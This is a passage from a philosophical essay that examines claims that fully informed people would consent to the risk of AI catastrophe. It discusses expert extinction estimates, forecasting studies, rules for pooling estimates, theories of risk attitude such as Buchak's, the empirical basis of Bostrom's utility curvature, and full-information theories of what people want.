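*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates of the chance of "doom" from AI, ranging from under 0.01% for the computer scientist Yann LeCun to 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, and notes that people mean different things by the word. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

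Researchers also sound less worried about extinction when the question doesn't mention it. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes thousands of answers to an open question, in which researchers raised concerns far more varied and immediate than extinction. Portfolio cites a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, probably the same one, in which 3% named existential risk as their main concern. This doesn't refute the higher estimates, because a person can believe in a 10% risk of extinction and still worry more about something else. But a claimant can make experts look alarmed or calm by choosing which question to quote.

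### Whether evidence brings people together

If disagreement came mostly from ignorance, full information might remove it, and the question of what an informed person believes would have a definite answer. The Forecasting Research Institute has tested this idea twice. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, brought together subject experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and the median superforecaster gave 1%.

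The Forecasting Research Institute then designed a smaller study around the disagreement over AI. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 reading, forecasting and arguing with each other. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the study and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said that the arguments were not what had changed their views.

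Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the disagreement, because each group could summarize the other's arguments well. Both also thought powerful AI was about 90% likely to arrive by 2100. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction. The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. Its median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, compared with 2450 for the sceptics.

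Participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best they found would be expected to close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap. So a person with all of today's evidence, and even several more years of it, could still hold either group's view. The physicist Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, similarly attributes the dispute mainly to sincere differences in underlying assumptions. One of his examples is whether there is some cheap, easily made technology that could end humanity, a question today's evidence can't settle.

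More recent work gives ignorance a larger role in explaining the disagreement. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and another that sees it as a potentially uncontrollable agent. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety research. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation.

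Learning these ideas may make people worry, but people who already worry are also more likely to read about them, and a single survey can't separate the two effects. Field recruited most of his safety researchers through one fellowship programme in AI safety. He also found that the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning. Someone who knew both subjects thoroughly would be unusual in either group, and this survey doesn't show what she would think.

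Kestin and Soares surveyed people before and after a Harvard event on AI risk in March 2026. Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, presented the case for worry for about 13 minutes. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. In each survey, attendees chose one of seven ranges for the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment, assuming that AI companies proceed largely without outside interference. Among the 89 people matched across both surveys, the median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range.

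The attendees had chosen to come to a talk about human extinction, and their initial estimates were far higher than those of AI researchers. Kestin and Soares had no comparison group, and they acknowledge that attendees may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. Most attendees (61%) chose the same range before and after the talk. But nine of the 15 with little prior knowledge raised their estimates and none lowered them, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them. Familiarity with the subject had no significant correlation with estimates before the talk, but afterwards the less familiar attendees gave higher ones.

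An hour with one speaker moved newcomers by an average of 12 percentage points, while 80 hours of argument moved the sceptical forecasters by 0.02. The groups and questions differ too much for a direct comparison, but newcomers seem much easier to move than people who already have a settled view. Whoever informs the imagined person therefore has considerable power. A claimant who wants her to accept the risk could choose a speaker who is optimistic about AI, who might well move newcomers in the opposite direction.

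### How the pooling rule can reverse the verdict

A claimant might accept that experts disagree and combine their estimates into one. If four experts give 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%, the mean is 15.3% and the median is 5.5%. A third rule, the geometric mean of odds, first converts each probability to odds, so that 10% becomes 1 to 9 and 50% becomes 1 to 1. Multiplying the four odds and taking the fourth root gives about 0.033, which is a probability of 3.2%.

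An imagined person with a cut-off of 4.9% would refuse if she used the mean or the median of the experts' estimates, but accept if she used the geometric mean of odds. Her values, her attitude to risk and the experts are the same in each case.

The mean is correct if she thinks each expert equally likely to have the right probability, but high estimates dominate it. The median stays the same when the highest or lowest estimate becomes more extreme. The geometric mean of odds treats very confident optimists and pessimists symmetrically, so either can shift it a long way. The table shows what happens when one expert becomes more extreme or a fifth joins.

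| Estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 10%, 50% | 15.3% | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.001%, 1%, 10%, 50% | 15.3% | 5.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.1%, 1%, 10%, 99% | 27.5% | 5.5% | 9.3% |
| 0.1%, 1%, 1%, 10%, 50% | 12.4% | 1.0% | 2.5% |

Replacing 50% with 99% leads to refusal under all three rules. Adding a second expert who says 1% leads to acceptance under the median. So the choice of panel can matter as much as the choice of rule.

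Real surveys have the same problem. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median estimate was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. One of Jones's imagined people would accept a risk of up to 14% in return for a 55-fold rise in consumption. If disempowerment counts as death, she would accept the risk if the median were used but refuse it if the mean were used. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) points out that combining the same survey series' forecasts of when AI will reach various milestones also takes several judgment calls.

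More opinions help only if they are independent. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers AI Impacts' question. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, a much narrower spread than among human experts. Kauk warns that the models' answers probably reflect their training data, which includes published expert polls. Treating the models as 241 more experts would therefore mostly count those polls twice.

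A pooled number also doesn't show how unsure each expert is. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the total variation across its questions came from disagreement between experts, and about half from uncertainty within each expert's forecasts.

### Whose beliefs to use

The simplest policy is to give the imagined person the claimant's own beliefs. The result need not favour AI, since a person who would accept a risk of at most 4.9% would refuse given Amodei's estimate of 10 to 25%. But the claimant can then say only that people would agree if they shared his beliefs. Projecting his beliefs onto others in this way is especially doubtful if developers are more optimistic about AI than the public.

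Pooled expert beliefs are better because outsiders can check them. But somebody other than the person claiming that informed people would accept the risk has to choose the expert panel, the definition of catastrophe and the pooling rule, before anyone sees the experts' answers. Otherwise the claimant can try several combinations and report one that supports the claim.

If the purpose of consent is to avoid treating people against what they themselves think and care about, the best beliefs to use are each person's own after she has learned the evidence. This means giving up the idea of a single informed answer. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, 51% of researchers gave the worst outcomes a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave them at least 25%. If these researchers all had a cut-off of 4.9%, at least 51% would refuse. With a cut-off of 29%, at least 74% would accept. In either case,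 "informed people would accept" would misdescribe some of them. Nobody knows how the public would divide after learning the evidence, although citizens' deliberations could give some indication.

The remaining policy is to use a range. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade seems "not an unreasonable estimate", but also that "Nobody knows how to estimate it", according to the International Business Times. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, goes further, objecting in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. If she is right, even a range may overstate what anyone knows.

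Still, a range lets a claimant separate the verdicts that depend on a disputed number from those that don't. Suppose the range runs from 2% to 20%. A person with a cut-off of 26.5% accepts at every point in the range, and a person with a cut-off of 1.9% always refuses. If the range covered every published estimate, from under 0.01% to 99.9%, neither would get a verdict, so someone has to decide which estimates to leave out. That decision is open to abuse too, but it is easier to see than the choice of a single number, so I prefer a range to a pooled estimate.

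A person with a cut-off of 4.9% can't decide from a range of 2% to 20% alone. She could act on the low end, the middle or the high end, depending on how cautious she is.

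## Setting the attitude to risk

Two people can believe the same probabilities, want the same things and still choose differently. In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), the philosopher Johanna Thoma describes a patient who values each remaining year of life equally and must choose between two treatments. The first will certainly shorten her life by two years. The second has a 10% chance of shortening it by 18 years and otherwise won't shorten it at all. On average she would lose 2 years with the first and 1.8 with the second, so a patient who goes by averages will choose the second. A more cautious patient might give up the extra 0.2 years to be sure of not losing 18.

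Both choices seem rational to Thoma, and a growing number of decision theorists agree. If they are right, neither patient is missing a fact, and more information about the treatments wouldn't lead them to the same choice. Likewise, with AI, a claimant can't tell from the word "informed" which attitude to risk to assume people have.

### Two kinds of caution

Someone might refuse a gamble that is good on average for either of two reasons. One is utility curvature (γ), which means that gaining 20 years would help her less than losing 20 would hurt her. The other is that she weights bad outcomes by more than their probabilities, even if every year is worth the same to her.

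The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a theory of the second kind of caution, called risk-weighted expected utility. When a gamble has two possible outcomes, its value is

u(worst) + r(p) × [u(best) − u(worst)]

Here p is the chance of the best outcome, u is utility, and r is a function that turns p into a weight. The person is sure to get at least the worst outcome, so she counts that in full. She then adds the possible improvement, multiplied by r(p). If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility, in which she multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability and adds the results. If r(p) = p², she gives a 90% chance of the improvement a weight of only 81%.

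Suppose she can have 40 more years for certain, or a gamble between 60 years and immediate death. If death is worth 0 and each year is worth 1, she accepts the gamble when r(p) × 60 is greater than 40, which means r(p) is greater than two-thirds. With r(p) = p, her cut-off is a 33% risk of death, as in Bostrom's calculation. With r(p) = p², she needs about an 82% chance of survival, because 0.82² is about two-thirds, so her cut-off falls to 18%. With r(p) = p³, it falls to 13%.

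The table adds two larger prizes and two people whose utility is also curved. Their γ is 0.26, the value Bostrom uses for extra years of life.

| Attitude to risk | Cut-off for 60 years | Cut-off for 80 years | Cut-off for 1,400 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| r(p) = p, no curvature | 33% | 50% | 97% |
| r(p) = p², no curvature | 18% | 29% | 83% |
| r(p) = p³, no curvature | 13% | 21% | 69% |
| r(p) = p, γ = 0.26 | 26% | 40% | 93% |
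| r(p) = p², γ = 0.26 | 14% | 23% | 73% |

Caution greatly reduces the risk people would accept when the gain is 20 extra years of life. When the gain is 1,400 years, even the person with r(p) = p³ accepts a 69% risk of death. A claimant who assumes that people are cautious can therefore still conclude that they would accept almost any risk, by also assuming an enormous medical benefit.

The two kinds of caution can lead to the same choices. In any gamble between immediate death and a longer life, a person with r(p) = p² and no curvature has the same cut-off as a person with r(p) = p and a γ of 0.5. They can disagree when death isn't one of the outcomes. If both have 60 years left and face Thoma's treatments, the first chooses the certain loss of two years, while the second narrowly prefers the 10% chance of losing 18. The first person gives extra weight to the bad outcome because it is the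 worse of the two. The second is less cautious here because losing 18 years would still leave 42, and a γ of 0.5 has little effect between 42 and 60 years. So a claimant can't tell from one question about a risky operation which kind of caution a person has.

### Whether weighting bad outcomes is rational

Defenders of expected utility object that it is irrational to weight bad outcomes more heavily than their probabilities. Their main evidence comes from a puzzle that the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. The choices in his puzzle involved money, but a version with years of life works the same way.

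In the first choice, a person can have 40 more years for certain, or a gamble with an 89% chance of 40 years, a 10% chance of 60 and a 1% chance of immediate death. In the second choice, she can have an 11% chance of 40 years or a 10% chance of 60, with immediate death otherwise. Someone with r(p) = p² takes the certain 40 years in the first choice, because the gamble is worth 39.4 to her. In the second choice, she takes the chance of 60 years, which is worth 0.60 to her, compared with 0.48 for the chance of 40.

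No one who maximizes expected utility can choose this way, whatever the curvature of their utility function. In 89% of cases, her decision makes no difference, since she gets 40 years either way in the first choice and dies either way in the second. In the other 11%, both choices are between 40 years and a 10-in-11 chance of 60. So it seems she should answer both the same way.

Her preferences can also change as she learns more. Suppose she prefers the certain 40 years in the first choice, and someone offers to tell her whether she is in the 89% of cases where the choice doesn't matter. If she learns that she isn't, she compares 40 years with a 10-in-11 chance of 60, which is worth almost 50 to her, and she switches to the gamble. By her current preferences that switch is a mistake, so she has a reason to refuse the information even when it is free. This makes her an awkward model of a fully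 informed person.

Buchak replies that averages are a good guide for someone who faces the same gamble many times, but this person has one life and will get only one outcome. A guaranteed minimum is worth something to her, and a 1% chance of death matters more when it removes a guarantee than when she will probably die anyway. Buchak thinks that deciding how much possible gain to give up for a guarantee is part of deciding how to pursue one's goals. As for changing her mind, Thoma reports that Buchak and a co-author compare risk attitudes to plans or resolutions, which a person can stick to when she is tempted to abandon them.

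The dispute is still open. Thoma herself has questioned whether Buchak's theory explains the choices in Allais's puzzle. But the argument from repetition is especially weak for human extinction, which can happen only once. Even if the defenders of expected utility are right, people can differ in how quickly extra years lose value for them, so a claimant would have to find out their γ.

### Where the γ of 0.26 comes from

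Without discounting, Bostrom's γ of 0.26 gives a cut-off of 40% for doubling one's remaining life, because 1 − 2<sup>−0.74</sup> is 0.40. His low and high values, 0.15 and 0.35, give cut-offs of 45% and 36%.

He cites two studies. The number matches an average in one of them, *The Validity of QALYs under Non-Expected Utility* (Bleichrodt and Pinto, 2005). (QALYs, or quality-adjusted life-years, count a year in poor health as less than a full year.) Bleichrodt and Pinto asked 51 economics students in Barcelona to imagine having either disease A or disease B, with equal probability. One treatment would give them 55 years in good health if they had A, but none if they had B. The other would give them 45 years if they had A and some smaller number if they had B. Each student chose the number of years for B that made the two treatments equally attractive, and the median answer was 2.3.

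Bleichrodt and Pinto then gave the first treatment that many years for disease B instead of none, and asked again. After six rounds, the median had reached 22.6 years. Each step compensated for the same loss of ten years under disease A, but the steps grew from 2.3 years to 5.3, so later years were worth less to the students. The researchers fitted a power function to each student's answers, and the average power was 0.74, which corresponds to a γ of 0.26.

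Wakker and Deneffe developed this method in 1996 to measure curvature correctly even if people don't weigh outcomes by their probabilities. The 0.26 therefore leaves out any caution that comes from how people weigh probabilities. Attema, Brouwer and L'haridon (2013), in *Prospect theory in the health domain*, measured both kinds of caution in 80 students in Rotterdam. The students imagined having 30 years left to live and chose between drugs that added a fixed number of years and drugs that had equal chances of adding more or fewer. They valued each extra year almost as much as the one before, and most of their caution came from treating a 50% chance as if it were about 46%. If r(p) is a power of p, combining this weighting with a γ of 0.26 lowers the cut-off for doubling one's life only from 40% to 37%.

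Some support also comes from people who had faced a serious illness. Bleichrodt and Pinto describe an earlier study of testicular cancer patients, in which the median patient was indifferent between four years for certain and a coin toss between ten years and immediate death. Curvature alone would explain this with a γ of 0.24, very close to Bostrom's number. The same indifference is possible without curvature if the patient gave a 50% chance a weight of 40%.

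### Whether it applies to everyone and to 1,400 years

The students also differed from each other. About 59% valued later years less, and about 27% valued all years equally. A student one standard deviation from the average has a cut-off of roughly 34% or 46% for doubling her life, so a single γ would misdescribe many of them even if the average were right for the whole world.

The participants were students, but Bleichrodt and Pinto cite a review that found no systematic difference between convenience samples and representative ones in studies of this kind. A much larger study, *Quality-Adjusted Life-Years without Constant Proportionality*, asked 5,367 online respondents to compare longer lives in poor health with shorter lives in good health. Its results also support a power function, but the choices involved no risk. Bostrom's other source, *Towards a better QALY model* (Abellán-Perpiñán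 and Pinto-Prades, 2006), used trade-offs between length and quality of life and found a power of 0.65, the basis for his high γ of 0.35.

The bigger problem is the length of the lives. Bleichrodt and Pinto fitted a power function that stops at about 23 years, and Bostrom extends it to 1,400. Bleichrodt and Pinto also fitted an exponential function, which levels off as a life gets longer, and found no significant difference in how well the two matched the students' answers. A claimant therefore can't use those answers to choose between them. At 1,400 years, the power function gives a now-or-never cut-off of 93%, while the exponential function, with their average parameter, gives about 16%.

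Bostrom also tests an exponential function and finds launch dates broadly similar to his main results. But he sets its curvature to match the 0.26 at the scale of life after a successful launch, which makes it about a tenth as strong as the curvature in the students' answers. This is partly defensible because he has already discounted distant years, and discounting may be one reason the students valued later years less. Adding their full curvature could therefore count the same impatience twice. His main model may also do this to a mild degree, which would make his imagined person slightly too cautious.

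Attema and colleagues left immediate death out of their questions because earlier studies had found that it distorts people's answers. That was sensible for their purpose, but an AI catastrophe would bring immediate death. None of these experiments asked people to risk the lives of their children and everyone they know along with their own.

The most useful test would be to ask a representative sample, including the old, the sick and the poor, what chance of immediate death they would accept to double their remaining years in good health. If most accepted 35% and refused 45%, their answers would fit a γ of 0.26. If most refused anything above 10%, their γ would be at least 0.85, and a person with a γ of 0.85 accepts no more than about 42% even for 1,400 years. Questions about 100, 300 and 1,000 years could then show whether people's willingness to take risks levels off. Answers to such strange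 questions might not be very stable, but anyone who relies on the 93% figure is already predicting them.

### Choosing the attitude for someone else

Even a good measurement would give a spread of attitudes, and someone would still have to choose one. Thoma distinguishes three views on how to take risks for another person. On the first, the chooser may use any rational attitude, including his own. On the second, he must use one particular attitude, whatever he or the other person is like. On the third, he must defer to the other person's attitude as far as he can discover it.

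Someone who claims that a fully informed person would consent to a risk is predicting her choice. That choice depends partly on her attitude to risk, so he has to use her attitude in the prediction. If he uses his own, he may still have an argument that the risk is permissible, but that argument doesn't depend on her agreement.

Deference has its own defenders. Some argue that a person's attitude to risk helps determine which gambles are in her interest, and others that respect for autonomy requires it. Nicholas Makins applies the idea to medicine, arguing that doctors should consider patients' attitudes to risk as well as their preferences about outcomes, according to Philosophy and Medicine's *Should doctors take more risks when treating risk seeking patients?*

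Thoma is less sure, because the case for deference depends on what an attitude to risk is. Suppose a doctor gives the cautious patient the second treatment, and she is lucky and loses no years. If she cared only about years, she got everything she wanted, but if she also cared about avoiding the chance of a terrible loss, the doctor took something from her even though it turned out well. In the first case, her caution might be no more important than a habit of picking the left of two identical lettuces, which nobody has a duty to respect. But if it is part of her character, overriding it looks more like what Enoch calls alienation. Thoma adds that a cautious person might be happy for someone acting for her to be more daring, so her own gambles may not show what she would want a developer to do for her.

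### Buchak's cautious default

Nobody knows the attitudes to risk of all eight billion people. *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Buchak, 2017) uses the principle that we should defer to a person's attitude to risk when we know it, and otherwise choose as the most cautious *reasonable* person would. Buchak counts some rational attitudes as unreasonable, including extreme caution and a taste for gambling.

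Buchak's reason is that people couldn't reasonably complain that we were too cautious on their behalf, as long as we stayed within reasonable limits, but they could complain if we took more risk than they would have. Thoma objects that Buchak doesn't explain this asymmetry. Someone who misses a cure because a stranger was cautious on their behalf also seems to have a complaint.

Buchak has since offered another reason, which is that a risky choice for one person resembles a distribution among her possible future selves, and the worst-off of them deserve special concern. Thoma asked her why this concern should stop once we know that a person is happy to gamble. Buchak later argued, in a July 2026 talk, that risky choice and distribution are closely connected problems, and that a single framework should cover people whether or not we know their attitude to risk.

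If r(p) = p³ is the most cautious reasonable attitude, a claimant who follows Buchak's principle may impose at most a 13% risk of death in exchange for 60 years instead of 40. If r(p) = p<sup>10</sup> is also reasonable, the limit is 4%. The principle therefore replaces the choice of the person's attitude with a choice of which attitudes count as reasonable, and a developer shouldn't make that choice himself.

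The principle could also help when the probability is uncertain. Thoma notes that one philosopher has extended it to ambiguity aversion, a dislike of gambles whose probabilities are unclear. A cautious chooser who faced a range of 2% to 20% would then act as if the risk were near 20%. If her cut-off were 18%, she would refuse, although she would accept a risk known to be at the middle of the range.

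Another proposal is to use the population's average attitude to risk, since honouring every person's attitude would be unworkable. Suppose half the population has r(p) = p and the other half has r(p) = p³. Averaging the two functions gives a cut-off of about 19% for the 60-year gamble. At a risk of 15%, the gamble is therefore acceptable under the average attitude, but the half with r(p) = p³ would refuse it. Averaging may be a fair way to make public decisions, but it can't show that everyone would consent.

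### The case for risk neutrality

Many policy analysts assume that everyone is risk-neutral. In health economics, they often measure how much people value different outcomes and choose the policy with the highest average value, without asking how people feel about the risk. There is a serious argument for doing this.

Suppose that Ann is cautious and Bob likes to gamble. Under plan A, Ann gets 9 extra years for certain, and Bob gets 20 or none on a coin toss. Under plan B, Ann gets 20 or none on the same toss, and Bob gets 11 for certain. Both prefer plan A. But if the coin lands heads, Ann and Bob get 9 and 20 years under plan A, and 20 and 11 under plan B. If it lands tails, they get 9 and 0 under plan A, and 0 and 11 under plan B. Either way, plan B produces two more years in total and shares the years no less equally. Respecting both people's attitudes to risk therefore means choosing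 a plan that we know will turn out worse overall.

Thoma describes several such results from social choice theory. A risk-neutral planner avoids the problem by choosing plan B, but a cautious planner may not. Nebel (2020) argues in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* that Buchak's method, extended to uncertain prospects, leads to choices that go against the unanimous preferences of rational people and to choices that guarantee worse distributions.

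These are good arguments about policy, but Ann and Bob would both consent to plan A. A planner who imposes plan B can claim that it produces more years of life, but not that they would have agreed to it. The same is true of a developer who maximizes average life expectancy for people who are not risk-neutral. The developer also can't rely on gains and losses averaging out across many people, as they do when a health service makes thousands of separate decisions, because an AI catastrophe would kill everyone at once.

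### What too much caution costs

Caution on behalf of others can lose them years of life. At a 15% risk of death, the gamble on 60 years gives an average of 51 years, so a chooser who refuses it because he uses r(p) = p³ gives up an average of 11 years per person. The loss is easier to see when someone has little time left. Suppose a patient will die in two years without an operation, which has a 50% risk of death but would otherwise give her 20 years. The operation would give her ten years on average. A guardian with r(p) = p³ would agree to it, but one with r(p) = p<sup>10</sup> would refuse any risk above 21%, and she would probably object to his refusal.

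*Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices* (Hecht 2021) goes further and argues that we may sometimes choose an option for another person that is both riskier and worse on average. We need a justification that this person can accept however the gamble turns out, and Hecht thinks this is easier to find when all her options are bad. As Thoma explains the argument, a gamble may be her only chance of a minimally decent life. Julian Jonker, by contrast, thinks a person's vulnerability gives us especially strong reasons for caution when we don't know what she wants.

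Hecht's argument suits someone who is dying or desperately poor, but not a healthy 30-year-old with a comfortable life, and a developer who launches a dangerous system takes the same gamble for both. A cautious default also has victims if it delays a launch that would have succeeded, because people go on dying in the meantime. The claimant has to count these victims, but can't treat their willingness to gamble as evidence that everyone else is willing.

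Being more cautious doesn't always make someone less willing to risk extinction. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has argued that a sufficiently risk-averse chooser who counts all future lives may have reason to hasten extinction, because the future could contain enormous suffering. Suppose extinction is worth 0, and survival has a 75% chance of a future worth 100 and a 25% chance of one worth −100. Survival is worth 50 on average, but only about −16 to a chooser with r(p) = p³, so she prefers extinction.

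If a decision-maker counts only people now alive, and their lives are worth living, death is the worst outcome and caution lowers the risk of death she will accept. If she also counts future people, some outcomes may be worse than extinction, and the same caution can make her more willing to risk extinction. Respect for people's own attitudes to risk gives little guidance then, since many of the people concerned would never exist if humanity died out.

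## Setting the values

The claimant also has to decide what the imagined person wants, and more information can change that. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know that the marriage would be unhappy. If she knew, she would presumably want something else. But information doesn't change every wish. A man who wants a grave beside his wife's will still want it after reading everything scientists know about burial. So the claimant has to explain which wishes full information would leave unchanged, and who may correct the rest.

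### What people would want if they knew everything

According to full-information theories, what is good for a person is what she would want if she had all the relevant facts and thought clearly. Sobel lists Henry Sidgwick, John Rawls and John Harsanyi among the supporters. He traces the idea to John Stuart Mill, who judged which of two things is better by asking what people prefer once they know both.

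The theories differ in how they improve the person. Richard Brandt (1979) described "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person thinks about the relevant facts repeatedly and vividly, while nobody praises, blames or pressures her. He counted the desires that remained as rational. A fear of dogs that came from one childhood bite would probably fade, but a love of music would not. James Griffin (1986) required only that the person appreciate the true nature of what she wants, so she can judge a career in medicine without knowing any astronomy.

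Peter Railton (1986) proposed that what is good for a person is what an informed version of her, acting as an adviser, would want her to want. In his example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated and milk would make him worse, so an informed Lonnie would want him to want clear fluids instead.

Railton's distinction matters for AI because the adviser and the person she advises can have different needs. Someone who understood every AI system might be happy in a world that depended on them, but she could still advise her actual self, who would struggle there without that understanding, to refuse. "A fully informed person would accept" can therefore mean that she would accept for herself, or that she would advise the rest of us to accept. The claimant has to show the second, since people without full information will have to live with the result.

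All of these are theories of what is good for a person, which is not the same as what she would agree to. Sobel explains that supporters have usually excluded some informed desires from a person's good, to allow for informed self-sacrifice. A mother who gives her daughter a kidney may know all the facts, but she doesn't do it for her own good. Consent doesn't exclude such desires, because people can refuse for any reason, including someone else's interests. If launching superintelligence would lengthen a grandmother's life, that gives her a reason to accept the risk, but she may have stronger reasons to refuse.

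### Whether one person could take it all in

In the mid-1990s, Sobel and Connie Rosati argued that no single person could have all this information. To compare two lives fairly, a person would have to know what each is like from the inside, and what some lives are like depends on not knowing about others. A woman who grew up in an isolated religious village may never have doubted her way of life, and someone who remembers a hundred other lives can't experience that certainty. She could forget each life before living the next, but she would have to remember them all at the end to compare them. Rosati added that a person who could appreciate so many lives would have a very different character from yours, so it is unclear why her wishes should decide what is good for you.

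One reply is that she only has to compare the options she actually faces. A heart patient can decide about surgery without knowing what it is like to be a monk. But with AI, one of the options may be a life of 1,400 years, and nobody has lived one. A person who had lived that long would have changed over the centuries, and might care little about the people or the faith that matter most to her now. If the claimant relies on that person's answer, he may be relying on values she doesn't share.

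He could instead ask what people would accept while knowing that they don't know what such a life is like. People make this kind of decision when they have a first child. This is a more modest claim, about people with ordinary good information, and someone could check it.

David Velleman (1988) found a different problem with Brandt's procedure. The same facts can reach a person as words, a diagram or a film, and each can move her differently. None of these forms is neutral. A film about a family's last day before an AI catastrophe and a film about a children's cancer ward could both be accurate, but the first would push viewers to reject the risk from AI and the second would push them to accept it in the hope of cures.

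Research on attitudes to extinction suggests that this happens in practice. When Bostrom posted his paper on the online forum LessWrong, a commenter quoted a study by Stefan Schubert and colleagues, which found that people who get the question in its plainest form "do not find human extinction uniquely bad". Many more people found it uniquely bad in another group, which the researchers had asked to consider the long-term consequences. This group thought about something they might otherwise have left out, but they learned no new fact about extinction. A researcher who asked them to think about everyone now dying of cancer would be prompting them in the same way, but toward the opposing view.

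A careful claimant could ask the question in several ways and rely only on answers that stay the same. Some people would then have no definite answer, and he couldn't count them as consenting.

Don Loeb, who criticized full-information theories in 1995, doubted that a desire gains authority just because it would survive full information. Knowing the facts doesn't correct every flaw in a desire. If a woman's parents taught her that her life was unimportant, she might accept a large risk even if she knew every fact about AI, and it would seem wrong to rely on her agreement. But a claimant who also imagines her without the effects of her upbringing has to decide for himself what a healthier person would want.

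### Why correct people at all

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), Enoch asked why anyone who thinks desires are what count would correct them. If we want to know the time, it makes sense to charge our watch's battery, because there is a correct time that doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were simply whatever the watch showed, charging the battery couldn't make the watch more accurate. Likewise, if things are good for people because people want them, there seems to be no independent standard that corrected desires could match more closely.

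Sobel summarizes the problem as a dilemma. Relying on people's actual desires gives implausible answers, as with the unhappy marriage, but correcting those desires seems to assume that the right answer doesn't depend on desires. Enoch allows that theorists can avoid the dilemma in one way, by openly proposing a revised idea of value instead of trying to explain the ordinary one.

A claimant might say that people who refuse a 10% risk of catastrophe would accept it if they were informed. If his only reason for saying so is that he thinks accepting is really best for them, Enoch's Transitivity Argument applies again.

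Sobel answers Enoch with the example of someone finding out which flavour of ice cream she likes best. If she is careful, she will cleanse her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry each time, and vary the order. These steps give her a more accurate idea of what eating each flavour would be like for her, and she can take them without believing that one flavour is best independently of her preferences. Similarly, it makes sense to check a coat's colour in daylight even if the coat is red only because it looks red to people.

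This seems to answer Enoch, but it also limits what a claimant may do. The tester may cleanse the taster's palate, but if he trains her to like pistachio, he is no longer finding out what she likes. Similarly, a claimant may tell the imagined person how likely a catastrophe is and what a successful launch would bring, but he has to let her respond from her own values. Sobel mentions that testers can work double-blind, so that nobody, including the test's designer, is looking for the answer they want.

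Sobel also doubts that philosophers chose full information to get answers they already believed in, since it is so hard to know what a fully informed person would want. This difficulty is less reassuring in an argument about AI, because if nobody can check what such a person would want, someone making the argument can claim she would want almost anything.

Correcting people's beliefs can go wrong when it removes their religious commitments. If the faith of Enoch's Christian Scientist is false, a fully informed version of her wouldn't hold it and would presumably accept the transfusion. The moral difference Enoch saw between her and the other unconscious patient would then disappear. To keep that difference, we have to imagine her conscious but still religious. The same problem arises for a claimant who predicts that religious opponents of AI would drop their objection if they knew there was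 no God. Even if he is right about God, the people he imagines have lost the commitment that their consent was supposed to respect.

### What people want besides a longer life

In Bostrom's models, the imagined person has essentially one aim, a long life of good quality. In a comment on Bostrom's post, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected that ordinary people also want their children to have happy lives, the world not to end, and a world they can understand. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences. He said he would not endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered, but that it might be part of a more plausible view and was worth studying separately.

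People differ even in how much they value a long life. On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, it is bad to die before about seventy, but living far beyond seventy is not much better than reaching it. Someone who holds this view and expects to reach seventy anyway would value AI mainly for a better life rather than a longer one. Bostrom thinks the view is appealing mostly because people associate old age with illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

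On the other hand, very few people arrange for cryonics, the freezing of a body after death in the hope of later revival. Bostrom told a commenter that current methods may already preserve people well enough, and he blames social obstacles for the low demand. He may be right, or most people may not want extra centuries of life very much. We can't tell from either piece of evidence what a healthy 30-year-old would risk for them.

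Bostrom argues that the effects of caring about family roughly cancel out, since old people may want to wait for the sake of their grandchildren and young people may want to hurry for the sake of their parents and grandparents. This might be true of the population as a whole, but caring about family can still change an individual's answer. Suppose a grandmother has ten years left and her granddaughter has seventy. In Bostrom's timing model, if safety work removes 10% of the risk each year, the grandmother would launch at any risk below 48% and the granddaughter at any risk below 11%. If each valued the other's life as much as her own, both thresholds would be about 35%. The grandmother would then wait rather than launch at a risk of 40%, and the granddaughter would launch rather than wait at 20%.

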